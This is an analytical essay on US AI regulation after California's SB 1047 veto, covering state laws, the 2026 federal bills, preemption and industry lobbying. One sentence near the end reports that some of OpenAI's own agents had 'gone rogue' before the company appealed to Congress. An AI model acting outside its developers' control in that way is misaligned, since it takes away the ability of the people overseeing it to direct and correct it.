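Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but accepted much of its supporters' case for state action. "A California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote in his veto message, "especially absent federal action by Congress", in a passage quoted by From the New World's *Need to Know*, a newsletter whose author had opposed the bill. Newsom said such an approach had to be based on evidence and science. He also disagreed with the view that California had no role in regulating the national security side of AI, which was OpenAI's main argument. He objected to the bill because it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and not because he thought the matter belonged to Congress.

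Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose something better. Senator Scott Wiener's office lists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford as one of the group's three leaders. Li had argued publicly that SB 1047 would "stifle innovation". The group published its final report in June 2025, and the next month Wiener rewrote a new bill, SB 53, to follow the report's emphasis on transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

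SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. It does not require audits, but Wiener predicted that an audit requirement might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

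Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, is the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* from Wiener's office. New York had already enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. New York still gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. A company can obey both laws by meeting New York's deadline, so the patchwork is mild, at least with three states. Members of Congress were complaining about a worse one even before Newsom signed SB 53. Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork of indecision’ from state AI laws* (2025) describes a House hearing at which speakers said the federal government must take the lead.

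The federal drafts of 2026 closely resemble these state laws. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act defined a large developer by the same $500 million in revenue as SB 53 and also combined published safety plans with incident reports. The FRONTIER Act's yearly independent audit resembles the Illinois requirement. State and federal drafters could both have drawn on the companies' voluntary commitments, so the resemblance doesn't prove copying. But such a specific shared threshold is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it is some evidence for the supporters' hope that a state law would make a federal one easier to write.

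Like the privacy act, the state laws have gained defenders. In November 2025, Matsui (2025), a House Democrat from Sacramento, defended SB 53 against federal preemption as "a common-sense framework", but said it could align with national standards if the federal government adopted any. When the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act appeared, the safety advocate Brendan Steinhauser welcomed the attempt but told the Washington Examiner that "the states should continue to lead on AI protections". The sponsors of the three main federal proposals of December 2026 seem to agree, since none of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

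## The claim that opponents would also fight federal rules

The supporters' third premise was that many opponents who asked for federal rules would have fought the same rules in Washington. If so, asking California to wait was a way of avoiding regulation altogether. Supporters couldn't check this directly in 2024 because Congress was not considering a federal version of SB 1047, so they relied on a thought experiment and on what opponents said about other bills. The companies have since had to respond to federal proposals, and their responses have differed a good deal.

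### "Support if Federal"

In August 2024, days after OpenAI's letter to Wiener, Mowshowitz asked the company to imagine SB 1047 as a federal law. Federal standards bodies and the Justice Department would do the work that the bill gave to California's agencies, a national computing fund would replace the state's, and everything else would stay the same. He asked whether OpenAI would then declare its position to be "Support if Federal", a phrase that echoes "support if amended", the label Anthropic had put on its own letter about the bill.

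If OpenAI objected only to a state regulating AI, it should have been able to accept federal rules. Mowshowitz doubted that it would, because Kwon had written a four-page letter without naming a provision that OpenAI wanted changed. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, asked Kwon to list "specific rules and standards" that OpenAI would accept if its competitors had to follow them too.

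A refusal would not have proved bad faith, because a company can sincerely believe both that a bill belongs in Washington and that it is a bad bill. Kwon's letter also warned about innovation and competitiveness, and a federal law could raise the same worries. Still, OpenAI had endorsed three federal bills that imposed no duties on it. It could have named one duty it would accept, and its failure to do so is some evidence for Mowshowitz's suspicion.

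Mowshowitz's other evidence was AB 3211, a California bill by Assembly member Buffy Wicks that would have required companies to label AI-generated content. OpenAI supported it while opposing SB 1047. He pointed out that AB 3211 would also have reached far beyond California and applied to AI providers of any size. He concluded that OpenAI had "no particular issue with regulating AI at the state level".

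OpenAI could answer that its letter left deepfakes to the states and reserved frontier models for Washington on national security grounds. That distinction is reasonable, since judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen may take classified knowledge, while checking whether an image carries a label does not. But OpenAI also objected in the letter to a patchwork of state laws, and fifty different labelling rules would be at least as awkward for a company with one national product as fifty safety plans. The example of AB 3211 therefore weakens OpenAI's patchwork argument but not its national security argument.

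Mowshowitz also wondered whether OpenAI wanted a commercial advantage, since it reportedly had a very accurate watermarking tool that its rivals lacked. That motive seems less likely, because the tool marked text and the amended AB 3211 covered only images, video and audio.

### What other opponents wanted

Supporters had the same complaint about investors. On 1 July 2024, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told the Silicon Valley investment firms Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) that neither had offered "a realistic alternative" for dealing with catastrophic risk. He had first asked Y Combinator for advice in 2023 and was still waiting for a detailed proposal from either firm. Y Combinator had called for a more "balanced approach" without saying what it would contain.

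This is a fair complaint about anyone who claims to share a bill's goal, but some opponents made no such claim. Four days later, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policies the number one threat to start-ups. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said California should be speeding AI up, not creating "the template to slow things down". Both statements fit Mowshowitz's description of the fiercest opponents as open about what they wanted.

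Aaronson tried to explain why so many technology leaders opposed such a mild bill. The only good reason he could think of was that they saw it as a stalking horse: once lawmakers accepted that AI might cause catastrophes, they would keep adding rules until they killed the industry. He noted that this argument applies to any AI regulation, so anyone who relied on it would presumably oppose a federal law too.

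The claim is probably right about opponents whose only argument was the slippery slope, but it is wrong about Dean Ball, who also made other arguments. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball complained that the bill was "clearly setting the stage for future regulation", but he also promised to update his views if evidence of serious danger appeared. In that case, he wrote, something like SB 1047 would be among the "lightest touch" ways to respond.

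A Microsoft lobbyist told Garrison Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law (Lovely 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). TechNet, a trade group whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, said AI safety was already "appropriately being addressed at the federal level". Lovely objected that the federal standards came from Biden's executive order, which Republicans had promised to reverse. TechNet's argument was weak because it asked California to rely on work that might stop within months, but it doesn't show that TechNet's members would have fought a federal law.

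Wiener's experience with net neutrality is better evidence. He told Lovely that in 2018 the telecoms and cable companies "kept shouting" for a federal solution while making one impossible in Congress, according to Obsolete. Industry groups sued to overturn the federal rules of 2015 and 2024, and the second lawsuit succeeded. They also said they would accept a law from Congress, though on milder terms. This is a precedent for an industry resisting much the same rules at the state and federal levels, but it involved different companies.

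### Evidence of sincerity

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that could license the most capable AI models and withdraw a licence from a company that broke its safety standards. That would have been stricter than SB 1047, which did not require developers to ask permission for anything. Altman testified four months before Wiener published his outline, so he can't have been trying to head off the California bill.

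He later changed his view, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous". The 2023 testimony is good evidence that OpenAI once wanted binding federal rules, but weaker evidence of what the company wanted in August 2024.

Lofgren's record is also mixed. Lovely reported that she had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from big technology companies and venture capital, and had hindered earlier attempts at regulation. But she and Eshoo had also repeatedly introduced the Online Privacy Act, which would have created a federal agency to police how companies use personal data. She probably would not have written that bill if she wanted no federal rules for the industry.

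Ball was consistent about which level of government should do what. He thought yearly audits of safety plans might be a good idea in the long run but were "surely a task best left to the federal government". When the August amendments required the state's new board to include experts on weapons of mass destruction, he took this as a sign that the job belonged to the federal government. He and Rozenshtein had made the general case for federal rules in June, before OpenAI or Lofgren did.

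Even proof of bad faith would not refute the federal objection, because federal agencies might still know more about bioweapons than California does even if Kwon was insincere. Motives matter more for claims that outsiders have to take on trust, such as OpenAI's warning that engineers would leave the state. They also matter for bargaining, because if some companies would have opposed any version of the bill, Wiener could not have won them over by weakening it considerably, as he did in August.

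### Attempts to block state laws since 2024

Opponents who ask Congress to override state AI laws may want federal safety standards to replace them, or no replacement at all. Only the second request clearly fits the supporters' prediction that opponents would also fight federal rules.

In 2024, Ball, Brian Chau and a third co-author drafted a federal bill that would have stopped states from passing laws like SB 1047. When someone misused a model, courts would have presumed the user responsible unless the user could show that the model had failed. States could still have regulated fraud, deepfakes and the use of AI in particular industries. Chau wrote publicly that laws like SB 1047 should be illegal "at least at the State level", which suggests that he would not have welcomed a federal one either.

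In August 2024, OpenAI told Wiener that regulation of frontier models belonged at the federal level. When the Trump administration invited proposals for its AI Action Plan in March 2025, OpenAI could have asked for binding federal rules. Instead it suggested that the government work with AI companies on a "purely voluntary" basis and relieve them of state laws. Nguyen's *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* summed up the aim as "freedom from state laws". The March proposal is the best evidence for supporters' claim that OpenAI would also fight federal rules, at least for that period.

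In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Lobbyists for Google and Meta reportedly pressed the Senate to keep the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it and asked for a federal transparency standard. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Route Fifty reported that Wiener later told a conference the proposal was so broad that it would have blocked state laws against deepfake revenge porn.

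While the ban was still before Congress, the law professor Peter Salib set two conditions for reasonably rejecting a state law in favour of a federal one. His commentary *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025), which the Institute for Law and AI republished, says that the critic should be able to describe a better law and should have reason to believe that Congress will offer it.

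Salib was criticising three scholars he considered unusually honest, Ball, Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier, so his conditions do not concern motive. OpenAI's 2024 letter met neither condition. It is harder to judge whether Ball met them, because Salib was addressing people who already agreed that catastrophic risks needed targeted laws. In August 2024 Ball did not think anyone had shown that need, so he did not yet have to describe a better law.

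In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order did not repeal any state law, which a president cannot do alone. It also asked officials to draft a national framework for Congress, but the administration moved against state laws before any such federal standards existed.

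OpenAI took a subtler approach in California. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, it wrote to Newsom asking the state to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if the developer signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025). The European option had some legal weight because a binding law underlies the code. But the federal agreements were voluntary, so for developers that chose that option, California would have replaced its own requirements with a promise to Washington that the company could withdraw at any time.

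People in the industry also began spending heavily on elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political committee called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. According to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026), super PACs they back want a national framework that would override state rules. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Spending money to keep an advocate of AI regulation out of Congress looks much more like fighting federal rules than asking for them. Brockman's donations were personal, though, and OpenAI's own position later changed considerably. Meta set up its own committees to support friendly candidates in state elections, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates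 who favour AI safeguards.

### Where the companies stood on the federal bills of 2026

Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reported that by July 2026, with industry-friendly legislation "foundering in Washington", OpenAI was lobbying state by state. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called this "reverse federalism", in which states would adopt similar laws that Congress could later turn into a national standard. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law that requires outside audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had earlier worked for another of SB 1047's co-sponsors, said he was pleasantly surprised.

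In September OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules, including independent assessments, incident reports and mandatory pre-release tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Days later Lehane endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, which CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes as OpenAI's first support for a federal audit requirement. SB 1047 had also included audits and incident reports, so OpenAI was finally giving something close to the answer Mowshowitz had asked for.

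OpenAI had also adopted much of the supporters' case for state action. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote, "Until Congress acts, states should continue to move to fill the vacuum." He still preferred federal audits, but in the meantime he backed a California bill to set up a system for independent assessments. He also warned against letting the perfect become the enemy of the good, as Aaronson had in his 2024 reply to OpenAI.

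None of this proves that OpenAI would have supported a federal version of SB 1047 in 2024. Lehane said the company had reconsidered some bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) reported that the appeal to Congress also came after some of OpenAI's own agents had gone rogue. The simplest explanation is that the company changed its mind, perhaps more than once, and that supporters were right about it in the spring of 2025 but no longer right by the autumn of 2026.

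Anthropic had never simply opposed SB 1047. In August 2024 it told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it did not formally endorse the bill. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft required outside evaluations but let evaluators certify themselves, and it made the Commerce Department go to court to stop a dangerous model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

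Anthropic was therefore asking for preemption with standards, though not very strong ones. Its case shows a limit of the "Support if Federal" question, because a company can sincerely want a federal law that is weaker than existing state laws.

It is less clear whether Google and Meta fit the prediction. Both opposed SB 1047, and their reported lobbying for the 2025 ban suggests that they were willing to give up state rules without getting federal ones in return. That doesn't show they would fight a federal safety law, and their views on the 2026 bills are less well documented than OpenAI's. Andreessen Horowitz is the most likely of the large opponents to fit the prediction, given its hostility to regulation in 2024 and its spending since then. But it too says it wants a national framework, and its stance on the FRONTIER Act's audits would be better evidence of its position than its general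 statements.

Preemption has become the next test of whether opponents would accept federal rules. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would have barred some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the July version of the FRONTIER Act also overrode state frontier laws. Hashim and colleagues called the survival of stronger state laws under December's three main proposals "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Some critics will not accept federal rules that leave those state laws in place. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it was "a unifying, preemptive statute". That position is consistent for someone who always objected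 mainly to the patchwork of state laws. It is much harder to defend for anyone who argued only that bioweapons are a federal responsibility, since a federal law would meet that concern even if states kept their own laws.

Supporters now have their own condition for federal rules. In 2024 Gandhi reassured members of Congress that they could always preempt California's law. But the September 2026 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which the bill's co-sponsors signed, also asked the Senate to leave states free to go further than federal law. The signatories did not want Congress to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones, and Anthropic's draft soon showed that this was a realistic worry. An opponent could still fairly reverse Mowshowitz's question and ask whether they would support a federal SB 1047 if it replaced every state law on the subject. Wiener and Mowshowitz said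 in 2024 that they would accept a strong federal law on those terms.
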